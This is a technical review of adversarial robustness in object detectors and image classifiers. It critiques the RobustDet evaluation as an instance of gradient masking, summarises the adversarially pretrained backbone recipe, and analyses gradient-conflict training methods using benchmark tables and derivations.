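Dong and colleagues tested both versions on PASCAL VOC. Besides the classification and localisation attacks, they used CWA, which attacks both losses while balancing the classes, and DAG, another attack on detectors. In the table below, CWAT means adversarial training with CWA.

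| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | CWA | Localisation attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 18.2 | 31.9 | 28.5 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 19.9 | 36.7 | 50.3 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet\* | 74.8 | 45.9 | 48.0 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

RobustDet lost 2.1 points on clean images, compared with 29.5 for MTD. For cows, it lost 3.1 points on clean images, compared with 45.1 for MTD. Under the classification attack, RobustDet scored 12.4 points higher than MTD.

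RobustDet's performance on clean images dropped more on COCO, a harder benchmark with 80 classes. It scored 36.7 on clean images there, against 42.0 for a standard SSD and 24.2 for MTD. Under the classification attack, RobustDet scored 20.6, the standard SSD 0.4 and MTD 13.0. In their supplement, Dong and colleagues also applied the method to Faster R-CNN and YOLOX, which lowered their scores on clean VOC images by 2.0 and 4.1 points respectively. They also report that RobustDet needed 18 hours of training to reach a loss that MTD reached in 44 hours.

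To see which parts mattered, Dong and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the triplet loss, RobustDet's score fell from 41.5 to 37.3 under the classification attack, but only from 45.2 to 44.9 under the localisation attack. RobustDet therefore kept nearly 90% of its apparent gain over the standard SSD under the classification attack, even though nothing explicitly trained the discriminator to separate clean from adversarial images. The detection loss alone may have been enough to train the discriminator to separate them, or the gain may have had little to do with separating them.

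The reconstruction loss had a larger effect. Under the classification attack, RobustDet\* scored 45.9 with it and 27.5 without it, while the version without the branch that predicts a distribution and samples from it scored 41.5. The branch alone thus made the detector worse, and the reconstruction loss more than made up for this. The position of the branch also mattered, since the score was 41.8 when Dong and colleagues put it at an earlier layer and 42.6 when they put it at a later one.

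On COCO, the branch lowered the score under every attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has too little capacity to reconstruct images from so many classes. When they limited COCO to the 20 classes in VOC, the branch raised the score under the classification attack from 6.4 to 7.2 but lowered the clean score from 13.3 to 11.7. This is only weak support for their suggestion, because the differences are small and the scores are far below those for the full dataset.

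### Why near-orthogonal gradients prove little

Dong and colleagues repeated their two conflict tests on RobustDet. In the loss-change test, training on one kind of image changed the loss on the other by less than 0.1 on average. In the gradient test, the clean and adversarial gradients were "almost orthogonal". They concluded that RobustDet had disentangled the two kinds of image and could learn both well.

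However, the way RobustDet mixes its kernels would produce this result even if the detector had learned nothing about robust and non-robust features. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined kernel $\dot\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the stored kernel $\theta_i$ is $\pi_i G$. If clean images get the weights $\pi_i$ and adversarial images get the weights $\pi'_i$, the inner product of their gradients over all the stored kernels in a layer is

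$$g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\pi'_i\right)G_{\text{clean}}\cdot G_{\text{adv}}$$

With weights of (0.95, 0.05) for clean images and (0.05, 0.95) for adversarial ones, the sum in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0475 = 0.095. The inner product shrinks to less than a tenth of its value, whatever $G_{\text{clean}}$ and $G_{\text{adv}}$ are.

The gradients also get slightly shorter, so the cosine and the entanglement measure are multiplied by 0.105 instead. The table shows how more sharply separated weights affect the triplet loss and a pair of gradients whose cosine was originally −0.9. The values are for two kernels, with the same weights for all images of the same kind.

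| Weights for clean images | Weights for adversarial images | Triplet loss | Cosine of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.005 | −0.04 |

Training the discriminator to separate the images is therefore enough to make the gradients nearly orthogonal. In an extreme case, every slot of RobustDet could hold a copy of an ordinary SSD's kernels. Any mixture of identical kernels is the same kernel, so the detector would produce the same boxes and labels as the SSD and be just as vulnerable. With the weights in the last row, its gradients would still be nearly orthogonal.

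Separate kernels do reduce interference, however. After a step on adversarial images, the combined kernel for clean images moves only 0.095 times as far as a single shared kernel would. The first-order effect on the clean loss shrinks by the same factor, and the effect of curvature shrinks by a factor of about 0.009. This would explain why the loss-change test also found almost no interference. Both results show that training on clean and adversarial images updated different weights, but not whether the kernels for adversarial images learned robust features.

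### The re-evaluation

Li and colleagues, who call RobustDet AARD, tested the trained network that Dong and colleagues had released. They used the original attack code and the same budget of 8, and changed only the PGD step size. Earlier evaluations had used steps as large as the whole budget. Li and colleagues used 20 steps that each changed a pixel by 2, a quarter of the budget. They also retrained the other detectors in the table.

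| Detector | Clean, 2022 | Classification attack, 2022 | Clean, re-evaluation | Classification attack, re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 0.7 |

RobustDet's score under the classification attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below that of the undefended SSD. It scored 3.9 under the localisation attack and 1.0 under CWA, slightly below the undefended SSD's 5.3 and 1.4. These differences are too small to show that RobustDet is more vulnerable than the undefended SSD, but the scores give no sign that it is more robust. MTD and CWAT still scored about 20, so the smaller steps did not defeat adversarial training in general.

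Li and colleagues examined the method and concluded that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations and that several small updates could easily bypass it. The scores are consistent with this explanation, because if the discriminator classifies attacked images as clean, RobustDet processes them with its clean kernels and should be about as vulnerable as a standard SSD.

Li and colleagues probably did not test RobustDet\*, because the clean score of 75.4 matches the version without the reconstruction branch. Their results also do not cover the COCO, Faster R-CNN or YOLOX versions. But all of these versions depend on the same kind of discriminator, and their published scores come from the same kind of evaluation, so there is little reason to trust those scores without a new test.

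The ablations have the same problem because they also used weak attacks with large steps. A component that adds four points against these attacks may add nothing against a stronger one.

### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves an attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial images. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the defence looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

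RobustDet is a mild case, because Li and colleagues were able to use its gradients. The original attack failed because its steps were too large. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker can add a harmful pattern to an image at any strength $t$ from 0 to 8. The loss is $0.5t$ with the clean kernels and $0.1t$ with the adversarial kernels. The discriminator uses only the clean kernels up to $t = 5$ and only the adversarial kernels from $t = 7$, shifting steadily from one to the other in between. For simplicity, suppose the two losses mix in the same proportions as the kernels.

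With steps of 8, the attack goes from 0 to 8, where the loss is 0.8. The gradient there still points towards a stronger pattern, but that would exceed the budget, so the attack stays at 8 however many steps it takes. With steps of 2, it reaches 2, then 4, then 6. At 6, the discriminator has begun to shift to the adversarial kernels and the loss falls as $t$ increases, so the next step returns to 4. After 20 steps, the attack ends at 4 with a loss of 2.0, which is 2.5 times the loss at 8. The gradients were correct in both attacks, but the larger step skipped the region where the detector was weak.

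The same example shows why adding more steps may not expose the problem. Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet with a single-step attack and with 5, 10 and 20 steps of PGD, and took its high scores as evidence that its robustness generalised. But if every step is as large as the budget, a longer attack can keep missing the same region. A pixel that starts at its original value can only move to −8, 0 or +8 relative to it, however many steps the attack takes. With steps of 2, it can take nine values.

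Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that do not use the network's gradients work better than attacks that do.
- Random changes to an image succeed where gradient-based attacks fail.
- A much larger budget does not make attacks more successful, or an unlimited budget still leaves some of them failing.

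All of Dong and colleagues' PGD tests used a budget of 8, so they could not have revealed the last of these signs.

### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider testing against such attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. They warn that standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against other defences. Their checklist includes trying different step sizes and checking that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack more successful. They also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, since a defence can overfit to it. Dong and colleagues' PGD tests did not follow this last piece of advice, although their tests with CWA and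 DAG added some variety.

The attack by Li and colleagues was adaptive only in that it followed the gradient of the final loss through the whole detector, including the discriminator. It had no component designed to fool the discriminator. A more specialised attack could add a loss term that keeps the discriminator's output close to its value for clean images, but this proved unnecessary against RobustDet.

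*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a defence that compares the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, which outlines each object, and flags an image when the two disagree. The basic attack targets one model and usually causes a large disagreement, so the paper also tests an attack that rewards errors and has an added term that rewards agreement between the models. On one pair of models, this attack raised the agreement score from 0.1 or less to 0.52, compared with 0.91 on clean images, and still reduced both models to below 3 mAP. The defence became less reliable as the attack gave more weight to agreement, but Chen and colleagues found that it still distinguished clean from attacked images well.

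Both the original evaluation of RobustDet and the re-evaluation ran PGD for only 20 steps per image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recommended practice is now to run thousands. A longer attack could hardly change the conclusion about RobustDet, which already scores close to zero, but it could lower the scores of MTD and CWAT, so their remaining robustness is less certain.

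### What the discriminator would have to do

An attacker can defeat RobustDet with an image that the discriminator classifies as clean and that fools the clean kernels, or with one that the discriminator classifies as adversarial but that still fools the adversarial kernels. The clean kernels are probably about as vulnerable as a standard SSD, so the first attack is easy unless the discriminator flags almost every image that would fool them. RobustDet therefore replaces the problem of building a robust detector with that of building a robust discriminator, and on some data no discriminator can succeed.

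Recognising only large perturbations is not enough, because smaller ones also do a lot of damage. When Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended Faster R-CNN on driving scenes, its score fell from 30.2 to 18.7 at a perturbation budget of 4 and to 4.2 at a budget of 8.

The 2022 scores still support the narrower claim that a single network can do fairly well on both clean and adversarial images when it can tell them apart. The network scored 75.4 on clean images and 41.5 on adversarial ones made with the kinds of attack used in training. Being robust is much harder, because a real attacker can choose images that the network does not recognise as adversarial.

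It is also unclear whether the adversarial kernels are robust on their own. Dong and colleagues report no test of this, but one could fix the discriminator's output at its value for adversarial images and then attack the detector. RobustDet would then be an ordinary detector with one set of weights. If its scores on clean and attacked images resembled MTD's, the adversarial kernels would contain a normal robust detector that attackers could avoid by fooling the discriminator.

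### Continued use of the original results

Dong, Wei and Lin do not appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation. The official code page for their 2022 paper gives commands for training and attacking RobustDet, but as of November 2025 it did not mention the re-evaluation.

Chen and colleagues still repeat the original claim that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images, and they do not cite the re-evaluation. They also put RobustDet's mixed kernels into a Faster R-CNN and trained it on driving scenes. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 16, this version scored 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the standard detector. On clean images, it scored 19.8, below the standard detector's 30.2.

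Chen and colleagues suggest that better training settings could improve both scores. Their version lost about a third of the standard detector's clean accuracy, so it did not reproduce the main advantage RobustDet kept in the re-evaluation. The score of 6.2 may also be too high, since they do not report how it changes with the attack's step size.

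## Detectors with adversarially pre-trained backbones

Dong and colleagues designed RobustDet to stop clean and adversarial images from interfering in shared weights. Li and colleagues' results suggest another reason detectors lose clean accuracy. Adversarial training usually starts from a backbone with few robust features and has too little data to learn new ones. They instead started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their Faster R-CNN applied the same weights to every image, yet it scored 11 points higher on clean images and 13 points higher under attack than one trained in the usual way.

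Li and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the usual practice of starting from a backbone pre-trained on clean images. The first is that such a backbone is vulnerable to attack. The second is that adversarial training needs much more data than standard training, and the VOC training set has only 16,551 images. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, adversarial training discourages the non-robust features that the backbone relies on, and the detector has few images from which to learn robust ones.

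### The recipe

The recipe has two stages and leaves the detector's architecture unchanged.

1. Initialise the backbone with weights from adversarial training on ImageNet.
2. Adversarially train the whole detector on the detection dataset, with a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the rate for the other layers.

The backbone's low learning rate helps preserve its robust features while the new layers train at the normal rate. For VOC, Li and colleagues used a common image network, ResNet-50, that other researchers had trained and released. They used the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight.

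The second stage uses FreeAT to reduce computation. PGD training computes several gradients to build an attack before each update of the weights. FreeAT instead gets the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from a single backward pass, and updates the perturbation and the weights together. It uses each batch $m$ times in a row (four by default) and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation is close to that of standard training. On VOC, full PGD training with ten steps took about ten times as long and gave nearly the same result. It scored 68.9 on clean images and 32.4 under attack, compared with 69.7 and 32.2 for FreeAT.

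### Results on VOC

Li and colleagues tested the recipe with three kinds of training attack. Plain adversarial training attacks the sum of the classification and localisation losses, while MTD treats them separately. CWAT (class-wise adversarial training) balances the classes by weighting each object according to how many objects of its class are in the image. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under the classification attack with a budget of 8.

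| Training | SSD, clean / attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 / 1.3 | 80.4 / 0.1 |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 / 20.7 | 58.5 / 19.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 / 19.6 | 60.0 / 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 / 21.0 | 58.2 / 19.1 |
| Plain adversarial, with the recipe | 58.2 / 25.2 | 69.7 / 32.2 |
| MTD, with the recipe | 58.3 / 25.1 | 70.0 / 30.8 |
| CWAT, with the recipe | 57.4 / 27.7 | 69.0 / 32.2 |

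Without the recipe, the choice of training attack changed each score by less than 2 points. The recipe made a much larger difference, especially on Faster R-CNN, where plain adversarial training lowered the clean score by 21.9 points without the recipe and by 10.7 with it.

On SSD, the loss fell only from 21.4 points to 18.0. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on Faster R-CNN to its higher input resolution, which was 1,000 by 600 pixels rather than 300 by 300. The SSD comparison may also involve a change of architecture, because SSD normally has a VGG-16 backbone and the robust backbone was a ResNet-50.

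### Which parts of the recipe matter

The recipe changes the starting weights, the optimiser and the backbone's learning rate, so Li and colleagues varied these separately on Faster R-CNN. SGD in the table stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser in adversarial training.

| Pre-training of the backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
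| Clean ImageNet | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Clean ImageNet, then clean VOC | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Clean ImageNet, then clean VOC | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

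The three SGD rows give the most direct evidence because they differ only in the starting weights. Replacing clean ImageNet pre-training with adversarial pre-training raised the clean score by 20.1 points and the attacked score by 13.3. The adversarially pre-trained backbone also beat one that had additionally trained on clean VOC images, by 6.2 points on the clean score and 10.0 on the attacked score.

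The frozen backbone's useful features came from adversarial pre-training, since its weights did not change during detection training. Clean and adversarial detection images therefore could not push those weights in conflicting directions. The detector built on it still scored 64.5 on clean images and 30.0 under attack, better on both than any detector that started from clean weights.

With AdamW at the full learning rate, the same backbone scored 54.2 and 21.2, both about 10 points lower than when it was frozen. Because both scores fell, it is more likely that the detector overwrote good features with worse ones learned from a small dataset than that fine-tuning simply traded one kind of accuracy for the other. Backbone learning rates between 1% and 10% of the full rate all gave clean scores of 67.5 to 69.7, but a rate of 20% reduced the score to 63.4.

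Li and colleagues trained detectors with clean backbones for up to ten times as long, but the detectors' robustness still levelled off well below that of detectors trained with the recipe.

A trade-off did appear when they changed $m$, the number of times FreeAT uses each batch.

| Uses of each batch | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 |

Using each batch four times instead of twice lowered the clean score by 6.0 points and raised the score under attack by 6.5. This may be because FreeAT first trains on each new batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one, which does not target the new images and probably does them little harm. With two uses, half of all weight updates involve these mismatched perturbations, compared with a quarter for four uses. A smaller $m$ may therefore resemble mixing more clean images into training.

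The detector with $m=2$ was only 4.7 points below standard training on clean images, compared with 10.7 points at the default setting, and it was still more robust than any Faster R-CNN trained without the recipe. The loss in clean accuracy therefore depends on how much robustness the developer wants.

### COCO and stronger backbones

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a budget of 4 on COCO, which has about seven times as many training images as VOC. They added two detectors with quite different heads. FCOS predicts boxes from points on the feature grid without default boxes, and DN-DETR uses a transformer to predict all the objects as a set. They also tried ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone about the size of ResNet-50. The scores are AP50 on clean images and under the classification attack.

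| Detector | Standard training | Adversarial, clean ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The robust ResNet-50 recovered 39% of the lost clean accuracy on Faster R-CNN, 43% on FCOS and 25% on DN-DETR. ConvNeXt-T improved every score again, but it is also a better architecture. The standard column used ResNet-50 detectors, so the ConvNeXt-T scores are not directly comparable with it. A standard detector with ConvNeXt-T would probably score higher on clean images.

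A fairer test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the quality of the pre-training. Li and colleagues used two versions of ConvNeXt-T, which other groups had adversarially trained to 44.4% and 48.8% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images. The more robust version gave higher clean and attacked scores with all three detectors. On Faster R-CNN, the clean score rose from 52.9 to 55.4 and the attacked score from 29.8 to 32.4, but on DN-DETR the clean score rose by only 0.4.

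Robustness in the early layers seems to matter most. In a small experiment on image classification, Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into a shallow and a deep half and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Training the shallow half gave 80.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.6% under attack, compared with 76.2% and 9.9% for the deep half. They suggest that suppressing perturbations early helps because perturbations grow as they pass through a network. Dong and colleagues had found their negative entanglement values in the first few layers of an SSD. Adversarially training early layers can evidently work well on both clean and attacked images, though the two experiments used different networks and only Dong and colleagues measured gradients.

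### Other recent detectors

The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness also varies a great deal with the task. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the recipe to physical attacks, such as printed patches and patterned clothing. They trained on images with strong perturbations in small patches and faint ones everywhere else, then tested how well the detectors found people under attacks that took each defence into account.

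On a set of pedestrian photographs, an undefended Faster R-CNN scored 96.2 on clean images and 37.3 under a patch attack. The original backbone recipe scored 95.9 and 56.1, and PBCAT scored 95.4 and 77.6. Both defenses lowered the clean score by less than one point, but detecting people is a narrower task than distinguishing the 20 VOC classes. Robustness to small changes across the whole image did not always protect against patches. An FCOS trained with the original recipe scored 29.9 under the patch attack, while the undefended FCOS scored 53.9. The paper leaves open whether robustness to physical attacks inherently reduces clean accuracy.

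Results for *LipSSD*, which limits sensitivity through the design of its layers and needs no adversarial training, also depend on the dataset. On VOC, its more robust version scored 56.6 on clean images and 16.6 under a 40-step classification attack, against 78.7 and 1.8 for a standard SSD. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, the less constrained version scored 80.0 and 53.8, against 79.8 and 22.9 for the standard SSD. These attacks limit the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and the KITTI attack had a smaller budget, so the scores are not comparable with those at a budget of 8. The constrained detector cannot start from ordinary pre-trained weights, and the paper suggests that closing the gap on VOC may require a pre-trained backbone that meets the constraints. This fits the idea that detectors lack robust features to start from.

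Backbones can differ in robustness even without adversarial pre-training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares COCO detectors built on frozen backbones. The detector with a conventionally supervised backbone scored 37.0 mAP on clean images and averaged 12.3 under seven attacks. The one with Barlow, a backbone trained without labels, scored 37.9 and 18.8. The attacks were probably mild, because the supervised detector still scored 19.6 mAP under PGD, whereas the standard COCO detectors of Li, Chen and Hu fell almost to zero.

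Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR* that suitable robust backbones may not exist for every application. They trained a detector to find cars in aerial images, using fewer than 1,000 labelled images. Instead of adversarial training, they blacked out the backgrounds and pasted random patches onto the cars. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images and was up to 0.32 higher under patch attacks than with earlier defences, but confidence cannot be compared with AP50.

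### Fewer robust features or conflicting gradients?

Faster R-CNN improved on both clean and attacked images with the same architecture, so part of the earlier drop was avoidable even with shared weights. Conflict in those weights could still account for some or all of the remaining 10.7-point loss. Part of that loss may also come from pre-training, because adversarial training on ImageNet can itself reduce a backbone's clean accuracy.

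The two explanations are also compatible, because a shortage of robust features can cause gradient conflict. In the classifier with one robust and one non-robust feature, the inner product of the clean and adversarial gradients was −0.28 at a budget of 8. Suppose the classifier gains another robust feature, on separate pixels, with usefulness 0.7 and absolute weights that sum to 0.025. Its robust usefulness is 0.7 − 8 × 0.025 = 0.5, so it adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the inner product, which becomes +0.07. The gradients no longer conflict, but adversarial training still removes the non-robust feature's contribution on clean images. A robust backbone could help a detector in the same way and leave a similar loss on clean images.

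Li, Chen and Hu report no gradients with respect to the weights, so we cannot tell from their results whether the robust backbone reduced conflict. To find out, one could train two detectors that differ only in their starting weights, like those in the SGD rows, and record the inner product, cosine and lengths of the clean and adversarial gradients throughout training. If both detectors showed the same amount of conflict, then conflict could not easily explain the difference in their clean scores.

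Even if the detector with the clean backbone showed more conflict, the conflict might be only a symptom of missing features. The next step would be to remove the conflict with Yu and colleagues' gradient surgery, which deletes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Conflict would be the better explanation if the detector then caught up on both clean and attacked images, while continued lag would point to missing features.

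## Gradient conflict in image classifiers

Researchers have already tried to remove gradient conflict from image classifiers. Classifiers are easier to evaluate than detectors because they have only one loss to attack and a widely used strong test, AutoAttack, which runs several attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues) changes the direction of each weight update and reports a large gain in robustness, but tests with stronger attacks mostly do not confirm it. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) changes the loss instead. Its gains hold up under AutoAttack, but its ablations show that reducing conflict does not always make a network more accurate or more robust.

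### A measure that grows with the budget

Xue and colleagues measure conflict with

$$\mu=|g_{\text{clean}}|\,|g_{\text{adv}}|\,\left(1-\cos(g_{\text{clean}},g_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

This is small when either gradient is short or when the two point the same way. They prove that $\mu$ has an upper bound that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. Suppose an attack changes an image by $\delta$. If the change is small, the adversarial gradient is approximately $g_{\text{clean}}+H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the clean gradient varies with the pixels. The squared distance between the two gradients is then $|H\delta|^2$. Expanding that square and rearranging gives

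$$\mu=\tfrac12\left(|H\delta|^2-(|g_{\text{adv}}|-|g_{\text{clean}}|)^2\right)\le\tfrac12|H\delta|^2\le\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}|\delta|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^{\top}H$. If an image has $d$ pixel values and each changes by at most $\epsilon$, then $|\delta|^2$ is at most $d\epsilon^2$. (The paper gives the looser $d^2\epsilon^2$.) For a given network, doubling the budget therefore quadruples the bound.

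The theorem puts an upper bound on the conflict, but it doesn't show that conflict must rise with the budget. $H$ also depends on the weights, so training with a different budget changes the bound. The classifier with one robust and one non-robust feature shows what $\mu$ measures.

| Budget | Inner product of the gradients | $\mu$ | Half the squared distance between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
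| 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 8 | −0.28 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

A positive $\mu$ does not by itself establish gradient conflict. At a budget of 4, $\mu$ is positive even though a small step on either loss lowers the other. $\mu$ can also be small in a network with no robustness, because training only on clean images leaves the clean gradient close to zero.

Xue and colleagues tested the theorem by training a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten ones from twos in MNIST. The worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, so a weak attack could not distort the results. They weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally and tried attack budgets from about 13 to 77 on the 255-step scale. As the budget grew, $\mu$ rose roughly with the square of the budget, and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

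They conclude that conflict can harm both kinds of accuracy, and argue more generally that it leaves a network's weights "stuck in undesirable local optimal points". That cannot have happened in this experiment, because both losses of a logistic regression are convex, so their weighted sum is also convex and every local minimum is a global one. A larger budget both makes the task harder and moves the two gradients apart, so $\mu$ and the errors can rise together without one causing the other.

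Xue and colleagues also measured $\mu$ in two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and found conflict under several training attacks. They say their study was the first to observe conflict between clean and adversarial losses during adversarial training, although Dong and colleagues had reported it in detectors two years earlier.

### Gradient surgery and the projection rule

The remedy that Xue and colleagues propose adapts Yu and colleagues' gradient surgery, which removes the opposing part of each gradient when two gradients conflict. For the adversarial gradient, this gives

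$$g_{\text{adv}}'=g_{\text{adv}}-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{|g_{\text{clean}}|^2}\,g_{\text{clean}}$$

The result is perpendicular to the clean gradient, so a small step along it leaves the clean loss unchanged to first order. The method treats the clean gradient in the same way and then adds the two results. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) uses a similar projection, but its competing losses are the adversarial loss and a loss that trains for provable robustness. Its method prioritizes the adversarial loss when the training attack is strong.

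The rule in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* gives priority to clean images. The developer chooses a target cosine $\gamma$, and for each batch the algorithm computes the cosine $\phi$ between the clean and adversarial gradients. If $\phi$ is above the target, it follows the clean gradient alone. Otherwise it uses

$$g_*=g_{\text{adv}}+\frac{|g_{\text{adv}}|}{|g_{\text{clean}}|}\cdot\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}-\phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;g_{\text{clean}}$$

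This adds enough of the clean gradient to make the cosine between the update and the clean gradient equal to $\gamma$. Suppose both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.5 and the target $\gamma$ is 0.8. The two square roots are 0.866 and 0.6, so the clean gradient gets a weight of (0.8 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 1.655. The update's inner product is 1.655 − 0.5 = 1.155 with the clean gradient and 1 − 0.5 × 1.655 = 0.173 with the adversarial gradient. Both are positive, so a small step lowers both losses.

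The table repeats the calculation for other cosines and compares the rule with adding the two gradients. The changes are first-order estimates for a step of 0.1.

| Cosine of the gradients | Weight on clean gradient | Change in clean loss | Change in adversarial loss | Change in each loss with the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | −0.133 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| −0.5 | 1.655 | −0.115 | −0.017 | −0.050 |
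| −0.8 | 1.600 | −0.080 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| −1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cosine of −0.5, the plain sum also lowers both losses. The projection rule lowers the clean loss more than the plain sum does, and the adversarial loss less. Once the cosine drops below −0.6, the projection rule raises the adversarial loss. Because the gradients here are equally long, gradient surgery would keep the direction of the plain sum and only lengthen the step.

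When the clean and adversarial gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −1, their plain sum is zero and training stops. Xue and colleagues use this case to motivate their rule, which they say avoids getting stuck. But their formula also gives zero when the cosine is −1, whatever the gradients' lengths. Otherwise, the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the two losses in which the clean weight changes from batch to batch. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary training on clean images, so $\gamma$ partly sets how much robustness to give up for clean accuracy.

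### How robust are the networks?

Xue and colleagues compared the rule, with a target of 0.8, to adversarial training that gives the two losses equal weight. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rule raised clean accuracy from 82.4% to 86.6% and accuracy under PGD from 47.0% to 74.4%. The results at larger budgets cast doubt on the unusually large gain under PGD. AutoPGD, in the table below, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

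| Budget | PGD, rule / equal weights | AutoPGD, rule / equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.4 / 47.0 | 63.0 / 40.0 |
| 16 | 73.1 / 42.5 | 55.6 / 24.9 |
| 24 | 71.9 / 40.5 | 48.9 / 19.6 |
| 32 | 70.3 / 38.8 | 44.6 / 15.9 |

Quadrupling the budget lowered PGD accuracy under the rule by only 4.1 points. AutoPGD found many more errors within the same budgets, so PGD was missing adversarial images. One possible reason is the step size. The training attack took ten steps of 2, and an attack with those settings could move a pixel by at most 20 from its starting value, well short of a budget of 32.

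PGD was also weak against the networks trained with equal weights. At a budget of 32, a ResNet-34 trained that way scored 54.4% under PGD but only 8.8% under a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks outperforming many-step attacks as one sign of gradient masking. The PGD scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two training methods.

Targeted attacks, which push an image towards a particular wrong class, remove most of the apparent advantage. The paper's appendix includes attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At the largest perturbation budget, the ResNet-18 trained with the rule scored 81.9% under PGD but 9.0% under targeted AutoPGD, compared with 8.8% for the equal-weights network under the same targeted attack. Across four budgets, the rule's score under this attack ranged from 1.5 points below the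 equal-weights score to 0.6 points above it.

Matching the robustness of the equal-weights network with 4 points more clean accuracy would still be useful, but the AutoAttack results are less favourable. With a target of 0.8, the ResNet-18 scored 35.2% under AutoAttack. Raising the target to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.1% and reduced the AutoAttack score to 24.7%. The table with these figures does not include an equal-weights network, but Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and got 83.8% on clean images and 42.4% under AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but it suggests that the rule raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

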